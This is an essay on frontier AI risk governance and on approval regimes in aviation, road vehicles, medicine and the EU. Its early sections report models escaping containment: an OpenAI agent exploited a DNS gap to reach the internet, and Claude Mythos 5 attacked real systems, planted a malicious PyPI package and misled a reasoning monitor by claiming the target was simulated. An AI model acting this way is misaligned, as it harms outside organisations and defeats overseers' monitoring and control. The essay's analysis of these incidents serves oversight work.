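OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a model's whole life, which it divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It starts before release because a threshold set for public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, where the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release. Before each expansion of access, a safety review evaluates both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the document in detail.

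During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of separation that teams of its strongest models continually try to break through.

In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk. Before internal deployment, testers check whether the model tries to get around restrictions. They also replay records of past programming work to see how the model would behave.

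External deployment exposes the model to far more people, some of whom want to misuse it. OpenAI runs further tests, publishes the results in a system card, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse across many accounts at once.

OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

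When OpenAI published those guidelines, it had already stopped work because one of its own safety cases had failed. According to the company's report on the incident, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September, an agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and sent a question to a public chatbot.

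The first assumption was therefore wrong, but the second held. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run still took two and a half hours. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff missed the 30-minute limit from August by about two hours. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed.

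OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers. It now has a central "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The cutoff happens in the system that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the Control Room goes down, the output of frontier research models stops.

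This episode is good evidence that safety cases are worth writing. Because OpenAI had written down its assumption, everyone could see which part of the argument had failed and what had to change before work resumed. The episode is weaker evidence that a developer can review its own case, since the agent found the gap before the reviewers did.

### What the published frameworks commit companies to

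Outsiders can at least compare developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scores those of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

The criteria fall into four areas. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will tolerate and which measurements would show that the risk had exceeded that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

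Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |
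| Overall | 54% | 18% |

The four ceilings average (75 + 54 + 47 + 39) / 4 = 53.75%, which rounds to the overall figure, so the four areas appear to carry equal weight. A reader who cares most about who can stop a release might give governance more weight. That would raise the ceiling and make the typical company look even further behind what its peers had shown to be possible.

Most frameworks are vague about the decision to go ahead or stop. Companies write that they "may consider" pausing or will act "as appropriate", and it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. As a result, outsiders often cannot predict what a company will do when a test goes badly, or show afterwards that it broke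 its commitments.

There are good replies to the study. Its criteria follow a scheme for AI risk management that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had helped to write, so the scores partly measure agreement with that scheme. Stelling and colleagues also say that the scores may be low because risk management for AI is so new. The study scored what developers promised in their frameworks rather than what they did. OpenAI announced its August 2026 monitoring rules in a separate post, so scoring only the framework's text would have missed them. The scores also describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own.

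Companies also have good reasons to use vague wording. They cannot list in advance every safeguard for an ability that no model has yet shown, and a precise promise about the wrong test would be worse than a flexible one. But they should still name the person who can say no, since they can do that without knowing anything about future models.

### Costs, rivals and rewritten promises

The argument from liability depends on developers paying for the harm they cause. They will often pay for only part of it, since victims have to prove that the model was responsible, and no company can pay out more than it owns. By the L / (G + L) rule from the pedestrian detector example, a loss of 99 times the gain puts the threshold for trusting a system at 99%. If the developer expects to pay only 9 times the gain, its own threshold is 90%. A developer whose tests indicate a 95% probability of success would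 then release the system, although everyone else would be better off if it waited.

The developer usually keeps only part of the gain too, because its customers also benefit, and this makes it more cautious. If it kept half, its threshold would be 9 / 9.5, or just under 95%, which is still well below 99%. Liability works much better when a company can fully pay for the harm, as with a faulty invoice program.

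Competition may weaken standards further. According to AINews, OpenAI said when it revised its framework in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Developers can defend such clauses by arguing that a careful company that stops alone just loses its customers to a careless one. But every company can reason this way about the others, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could then fall across the industry.

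OpenAI's pauses show that a company can slow down despite its rivals. OpenAI says that securing its research computers brought "great cost and delays". Its August slowdown was partly a response to test results on Astra, not only to a break-in. Anthropic did not follow. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, and points out that neither company was stopping.

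A developer can also rewrite its own rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and later clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause even where the policy does not require it, which leaves the decision in those cases to Anthropic.

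Anthropic has also loosened its rules in smaller ways. After it finished one round of tests three days late, it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic publishes its reasons for changing its rules. It says that the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality testing. It also logs each revision and marks the altered text in most of them. Stelling and colleagues found that missing change logs at other companies made it hard to tell honest adaptation from retreat. Some of Anthropic's revisions have also tightened the rules. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The company issued five versions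 between February and July 2026, and few legislatures could correct a bad rule that quickly.

Some revisions are harder to trust because of their timing. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached the top threshold. OpenAI said it wanted a broader approach that also covered training, so the new rules may well be stricter. But a company that rewrites a limit just as its model reaches it can't easily show outsiders that the model didn't influence the new wording.

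The company also chooses who applies the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for each type of danger reported to the head of safety.

Another objection is that outsiders see little of what happens before release. In OpenAI's process, outside testing and the system card come at the last of the three stages. By then, staff have been using the model with access to source code and internal messages. The July and September incidents happened even earlier, during research.

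A company can badly misjudge this hidden period. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls paying close attention to agents' records "101 of agent monitoring".

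OpenAI can reply that it has since become more open. It let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research write their own reports on the break-in, and any employee can now propose an incident for publication. If people inside the company disagree about publishing, the Safety Advisory Group decides. That group is also internal, so outsiders still depend on the company to tell them that an incident has happened.

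### When models under test entered real systems

Anthropic's own incidents are a good test of how well a developer judges itself. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and changed the company's explanation.

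All four happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and the connection was open.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

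In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Its main evidence was that the models repeatedly called the environment a simulation in their written reasoning. For the September assessment, researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the target was real, then restarted Mythos 5 from points within it. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It withdrew its July explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

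Much of this supports leaving the judgement to developers. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records, then widened the search to 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It also examined the models' internal activity. An outsider would have needed Anthropic's records, models and computers to do any of this. The company published findings that embarrassed it, and corrected its first account within about six weeks. It found no sign that the models tried to hide what they did or pursued goals beyond the exercise.

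The same assessment also contains much that supports critics of this view. The fourth incident happened in January, but nobody noticed it until August. The first search missed the relevant records, and staff found them only while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. Tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The company's first explanation, which it reached hurriedly and on its own, reflected better on its model than the later one did.

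Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The figures show improvement but not whether 30% is acceptable, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems. Anthropic also checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the original incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a separate monitor that reads the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

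Outside testers have had trouble with the same model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Moving tests to a public body would not by itself have kept the model out of other people's systems.

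Developers seem best placed to investigate such incidents, at least while only they have the records. But the change between July and September is a reason for others to help decide what an incident means.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

When a developer judges its own systems, its employees are often the first to know if a judgement is wrong. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

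OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

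A company whose models can find unknown security flaws has good reason to control who learns what, since a careless disclosure could help an attacker. It may also need to enforce its rules against people with good motives. But outside evaluators can't ask about problems they have never heard of, so they need the company's employees to talk to them frankly.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI wrote the policies, ran the investigation and holds most of the evidence. Neither account would show whether any particular model was safe. If OpenAI's account is correct, it enforced an ordinary rule, though other employees may still be less willing to speak up. If the researchers' account is correct, the company punished a kind of contact that self-judgement depends on.

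Developers can clarify in advance what staff may say. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. On 16 November, five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that cover discussions with employees and how to resolve disputes.

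## The view that a public authority should approve systems before use

An aviation authority, which earns nothing from the sale, has to examine an airliner's design before the manufacturer can sell it, even if the manufacturer's own engineers trust it. Some people want the same rule for machine learning systems, so that nobody uses one in a dangerous setting until a public body has agreed that it is safe enough. Regulators call this type approval.

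The main argument is that a company profits from release and so should not be the one to permit it. A developer that judges its own system can release it despite a doubtful test result, but if approval is required, it must convince the authority before it can sell the system. Approval should also ease the pressure from rivals. A carmaker that spends an extra year testing its pedestrian detector loses less if its competitors' detectors have to pass the same examination.

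The best-known example comes from medicine. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety. The company still had no approval when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children in other countries and very few in the United States. Flying also became far safer under strict approval, but engines, pilot training and accident investigation improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from approval.

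An authority also needs requirements to judge systems against. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues use "certification" to mean a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. They reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no method yet existed for certifying learned systems in this sense. Regulators have been trying to develop one since then.

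### Aviation

Engineers who certify ordinary aircraft software check that their tests have run every part of the code. This check is almost worthless for a neural network because every input uses nearly the whole network, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all need approval for such systems.

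The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to provide "learning assurance" instead. This means evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the finished component performs as required and copes with unfamiliar or disturbed inputs. EASA set out the process in a concept paper of March 2024. In simplified form, an applicant does the following:

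1. It writes requirements for the learned component and defines the conditions the component must handle, down to details such as brightness and the blur from a vibrating camera.
2. It sets standards for the data, including their origin, the accuracy of the labels and how well they represent those conditions. It keeps separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. It trains the model and puts a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do on new data.
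4. It tests the trained model on independent data, including rare conditions and slightly altered inputs.
5. It transfers the model to the aircraft's computer and shows that the transfer has not degraded its behaviour.
6. It records data in service and watches for declining performance.

Statistics provides a simple version of the bound in the third step. Suppose a finished model misses a share m of n test scenes, and somebody drew those scenes independently and at random from the conditions of use. Then, with 95% confidence, its true miss rate is no higher than

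m + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 10,000 scenes, the added term is about 0.012, so a model that missed 2% in the test would miss at most 3.2% in use. But the assumption about the scenes is hard to meet. If the collection contains too little fog, the bound is not reliable for flying in fog, which is why so many of EASA's requirements concern data.

EASA also considers how much authority a system has, and describes four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person who decides. At Level 2, it can act automatically while a person oversees it, and at Level 3, it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

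A separate scale rates how much harm a failure could do, from A for catastrophic to D for minor. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially accept learned components only at C or D, or only at D if they had learned from unlabelled data. For more critical functions, it did not yet know what evidence would satisfy some of its own objectives. An applicant therefore cannot get a learned system approved on this basis for a level A function, however good the test results. This seems sensible for an authority that knows it can't yet judge the evidence, though passengers forgo any benefit in the meantime.

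None of this guidance is binding. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, that would turn it into detailed specifications for Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal is the first of two stages, and that the second is to connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September 2026 as still moving towards requirements for each area of aviation.

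A draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released on 3 June extends its guidance to Level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning and systems that reason from stored knowledge. The draft was open for comment until 12 August. A blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), says it also introduces a credit for "net safety benefit". If a system clearly makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance by one level, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. The 2024 paper allowed no reductions for learned components. If the blog's account is right, EASA is starting to weigh the accidents a system prevents as well as those it might cause.

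EASA tells applicants what they must show but mostly leaves the methods to them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, had to invent a procedure for the early steps. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice, which are hard to store on certified aircraft computers. Their procedure described the operating conditions in more detail than earlier attempts had, but it meets only some of EASA's objectives, and an applicant would need much more for a full case.

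The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications instead of general guidance. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, the function is classified at level D. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA was no more lenient with the network for being a small part of a larger system.

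This let the FAA learn about the evidence at low risk. But when an agency settles requirements with one applicant at a time, other companies may not know what to expect. EASA has also handled early applications individually, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first approvals by the end of 2025. They want both agencies to publish clearer interim guidance for common uses.

### Who writes the aviation standard

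Both agencies will take much of the technical detail from ED-324, a standard that EUROCAE, a European association for aviation standards, is drafting with the American body SAE, which calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE has about 500 member organisations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The full members nominate candidates for the council, which approves each document before publication. Employees of Airbus and Thales chair the working group, according to its web page, *WG-114*. Regulators also take part in the group.

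The joint committee dates from 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but it is still a draft and the target is now 31 December. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its new rules. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and doesn't cover the finished model enough. FAA staff want measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, how confident one can be in the result, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and what the model does outside its intended conditions.

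A careful development process can still produce a bad detector, and a good test score can be misleading if the test scenes resembled the training scenes too closely. An examiner would need the development records to discover that. Requiring both development records and test results costs more, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate American and European procedures could make learned systems too expensive to certify. Their employers have a stake in this because they would pay those costs, but duplicated paperwork would not obviously make anyone safer.

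### Road vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving. They apply to systems that can perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, even if a person must be ready to take over. The rules cover a pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi, but not the same detector when it only helps an attentive driver brake.

The rules come in two versions because countries regulate cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the second version becomes law only in countries that write it into their own rules.

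Government representatives adopted both versions after about ten years of work. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, describes the drafters as mostly regulators and specialists from transport ministries, approval authorities and bodies connected with the car industry. Research organisations and charities also sent papers and technical advice.

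A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling dangers from design until the last car is retired. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that auditors must check these procedures. The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It must define the conditions in which the system may drive, including road types, speeds, weather and lighting, and show that its simulations are credible.

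After sale, each car must record safety data, and the manufacturer must report serious events promptly, follow up within 30 days where necessary, and submit performance figures every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the permitted conditions. The rules assume that the software does not learn during use in ways that change how the car drives; otherwise, the car would be running a system the authority had not approved.

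The rules set no numerical limit on risk. A system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, and somebody has to judge whether the evidence shows this. In the EU and Japan, an approval authority makes that judgement before the car can be sold, and it can question the simulations and demand further tests. The United States and Canada use self-certification, in which manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the national standards and the authorities check afterwards.

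The choice of judge matters more when the criterion is loose. If a rule required a car to stop within 40 metres from a given speed, the manufacturer and the authority would probably get the same result on the same test track. They could easily disagree about whether a risk is unreasonable. A company that had spent billions on its taxi would be under strong pressure to find the risk reasonable.

American law makes the new approach hard to adopt. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley notes, and a requirement to argue convincingly is neither. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its rules, though the text may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence. Canada has moved closer to adopting the text, and Transport Canada consulted the public on the draft in spring 2026. China told the drafting group in January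 that it was basing a national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Countries with type approval accept one another's decisions, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat the process in each one. Pedestrians in one country then depend on the competence of an authority in another. In the same session, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on the competence of approval authorities also applied to those that merely accept an approval. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. If companies can choose where to apply, the least demanding competent authority could set the standard for everyone.

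### Medical devices

The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Congress wrote the legal standards, and the agency explains in guidance how it applies them. The evidence it asks for depends on the regulatory route a device takes to market.

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

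The 510(k) route saves companies from proving again what is already known. But equivalence can weaken over a series of devices. A program that finds lung nodules may be nearly as good as an earlier one, which was nearly as good as one before that, even though no one has tested whether patients do better with any of them.

Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated*, looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They found none for 226, or 43%, and randomised trials for only 22. Companies may have given the FDA unpublished evidence, and a program that only measures the size of an organ on a scan may not need a trial. Still, a doctor can't assume that anyone has tested an FDA-authorised tool on patients.

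Regulators also have to decide how to treat devices that use machine learning when companies retrain them. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the effects the changes could have. For example, a company might plan to retrain its lung program on images from a new scanner, provided the program still finds at least as many nodules. If the new version passes, the company can release it without a new application. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

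Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve these plans in 2022. They deal fairly well with the complaint that approval freezes software, at least for changes the company can foresee. They also return part of the judgement to the company, which runs the agreed tests itself.

Some tools have reached patients without regulatory approval. Epic, which sells hospital records software, included an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the alert, which the FDA had not reviewed. American law exempts some software from FDA review if it only supports a clinician's decisions.

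In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert level they studied, the tool missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It still flagged 18% of all admissions. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so nurses and doctors would have had to check roughly eight patients to find one case.

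Epic objected that the study ignored the adjustments hospitals are supposed to make before using the alert. This is a fair point about one hospital's settings, but it also means the tool's quality depended on work that nobody outside the hospital checked.

The following year Epic revised the alert and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. In September 2022 the FDA published guidance that treated software for time-critical warnings, including sepsis warnings, as a medical device. In 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through the De Novo route.

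Approval might not have caught the problem, because reviewers could have accepted good results from a few hospitals and the alert could still have failed in Michigan. But reviewers whose job was to question Epic's evidence would at least have seen it before hundreds of hospitals relied on the tool.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers many systems that no sector regulator examines. It classes AI as high-risk when people use it for purposes such as selecting job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. It also covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Aircraft follow their own rules, which EASA must bring into line with the Act.

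The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. It must also judge that the residual risk (the risk left after its safeguards) is acceptable, though the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

Before sale, the system goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A company whose program rejects job applicants, for example, writes the risk assessment and decides whether it is good enough, though national authorities can check later. An outside body takes part in some cases, such as certain biometric systems and medical devices that already needed one.

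Legislators left much of the detail to JTC 21, a committee run jointly by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. They may show compliance in other ways, but these are harder and few companies will choose them. National standards bodies send experts to the committee. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies.

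The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, with the standards unfinished, the Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The committee's delays affected the law because requirements are hard to enforce when companies can't interpret them without a standard.

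### Delay, expertise and influence

Critics' first complaint about approval is that it is slow. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and was still consulting on guidance in the summer of 2026. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, or any fully unsupervised one before 2050. Developers of frontier models, by contrast, release new versions every few months.

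An authority also has an incentive to be too cautious. The public will blame it for a fatal accident with a system it approved, but will rarely thank it for accidents the system prevented. In the braking detector example, the loss is 99 times the gain, so the threshold is 99%. If the authority takes the full blame but counts only a tenth of the gain, its threshold becomes 99 / 99.1, or about 99.9%. It would then reject a detector with a 99.5% chance of meeting its limit, although people would be better off with it.

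Authorities can reduce this bias by counting benefits openly, as EASA's reported credit for net safety benefit would do. They can also let harmless uses through quickly, as the FAA did with the altitude adviser. Some delay is worthwhile, though. Anyone who thinks EASA should approve learned systems for the most critical functions has to explain what evidence it should accept.

Lack of expertise is a more serious problem, because an authority that does not understand a system can be slow and still get the decision wrong. In its September 2026 paper, EASA lists questions that authorities should discuss with applicants. Two of these, both of which EASA leaves open, are what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence the authority itself needs, and what it can review directly and what may need independent assessment.

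The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when an authority relies too heavily on the company seeking approval. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and its own staff did not fully understand an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The automatic system was conventional software, which is easier to examine than a neural network.

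Defenders of approval can rightly reply that reviewing a system takes fewer people than building one, and that an authority can refuse permission until it gets the records and explanations it wants. But the authority still needs some people who could have built the system, and it must pay them enough to stay. Otherwise its reviewers will ask only the questions the applicant has prepared for.

One worry is regulatory capture, in which authorities come to serve the companies they supervise. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) reports that the group that helped develop EASA's proposal included Amazon, Thales, Boeing and the training company CAE, as well as the FAA. Companies also chair the committee that is writing ED-324. One of EASA's conditions for recognising that standard is that it reflect a wide range of anticipated industry practices.

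Excluding the companies from the drafting would exclude most of the people who have built these systems. A written standard is also easier to challenge than a private understanding between a company and an inspector. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from non-members, and the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has publicly criticised EASA's approach. The association wants people to remain the only decision-makers and considers systems that nobody can understand unsuitable for critical uses. Taken literally, this position would rule out much of what EASA plans to allow at Level 2.

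Open consultation works best for groups that have the resources to read hundreds of technical pages. Some of the choices in those pages look technical but are about values. For instance, EASA's 2024 paper suggests that developers of less critical systems might reuse some training data in the final test, which would save money and make the test easier to pass. Airlines and manufacturers will notice such a clause, but passengers probably won't, so the authority has to consider passengers' interests without waiting for them to comment.

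Frontier models are also hard to approve because approval depends on a stated use. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will work, and the UN rules require carmakers to say where their systems may drive. Nobody can write such a description for everything a general-purpose model might do. An authority could approve the model for one purpose, such as summarising maintenance reports, but it would learn little about the model's ability to break into computers.

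Approval before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. An authority would have had to examine the test itself.

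## The view that developers should decide under outside checks

Some people favour a position between letting developers judge their own systems and requiring an authority's approval. The developer decides when to release a system, but it must write down its criteria beforehand, keep to them, and give outsiders enough access to check that it did. They favour this because an authority can find out whether a developer kept its promises even if it cannot describe everything a frontier model might do.

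The carmaker, for example, would publish its limit of 7% missed pedestrians and explain why it chose that limit. An outside laboratory would test the detector on its own scenes and examine how the company counted misses. The company could sell the car without anyone's permission, but if it sold one whose detector missed 10% of pedestrians, it could expect somebody to notice and a regulator to fine it.

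Supporters argue that this arrangement draws on both the developer's engineers, who know where the system is weak, and outside checkers, who gain nothing from its release. They also argue that checking takes less knowledge than deciding, because an outside laboratory can see that a detector misses more than 7% of pedestrians without knowing whether 7% was the right limit.

Employees can also take their concerns to outside examiners. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about model security at OpenAI went unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in. Examiners with a right to question staff might have heard those concerns in time, but might also have missed their importance.

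The weakness is that a company can set itself a lenient limit and meet it. Outsiders would then confirm that the company was honest, even though its detector still missed too many people.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with such advanced abilities. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

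Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a procedure that leaves the central judgement to the company:

1. The company writes a safety framework that states and justifies its risk acceptance criteria. These normally include measurable tiers of ability, much like capability thresholds. The company also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.
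2. It identifies the model's systemic risks and estimates them from tests and other evidence.
3. It applies its criteria, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

The safety margin has to allow for tests that understate what a model can do, for abilities that improve after the assessment, and for safeguards that people get around. In an invented example, a company decides that a model becomes too dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of simulated network attacks. Its past tests have understated models' abilities by up to 10 percentage points, and better tools could add another 5 before the next assessment. The company would therefore set its limit at 50 − 10 − 5 = 35%. The Code does not prescribe any figures. The company chooses the 50% threshold and the 15-point margin, and has to justify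 both.

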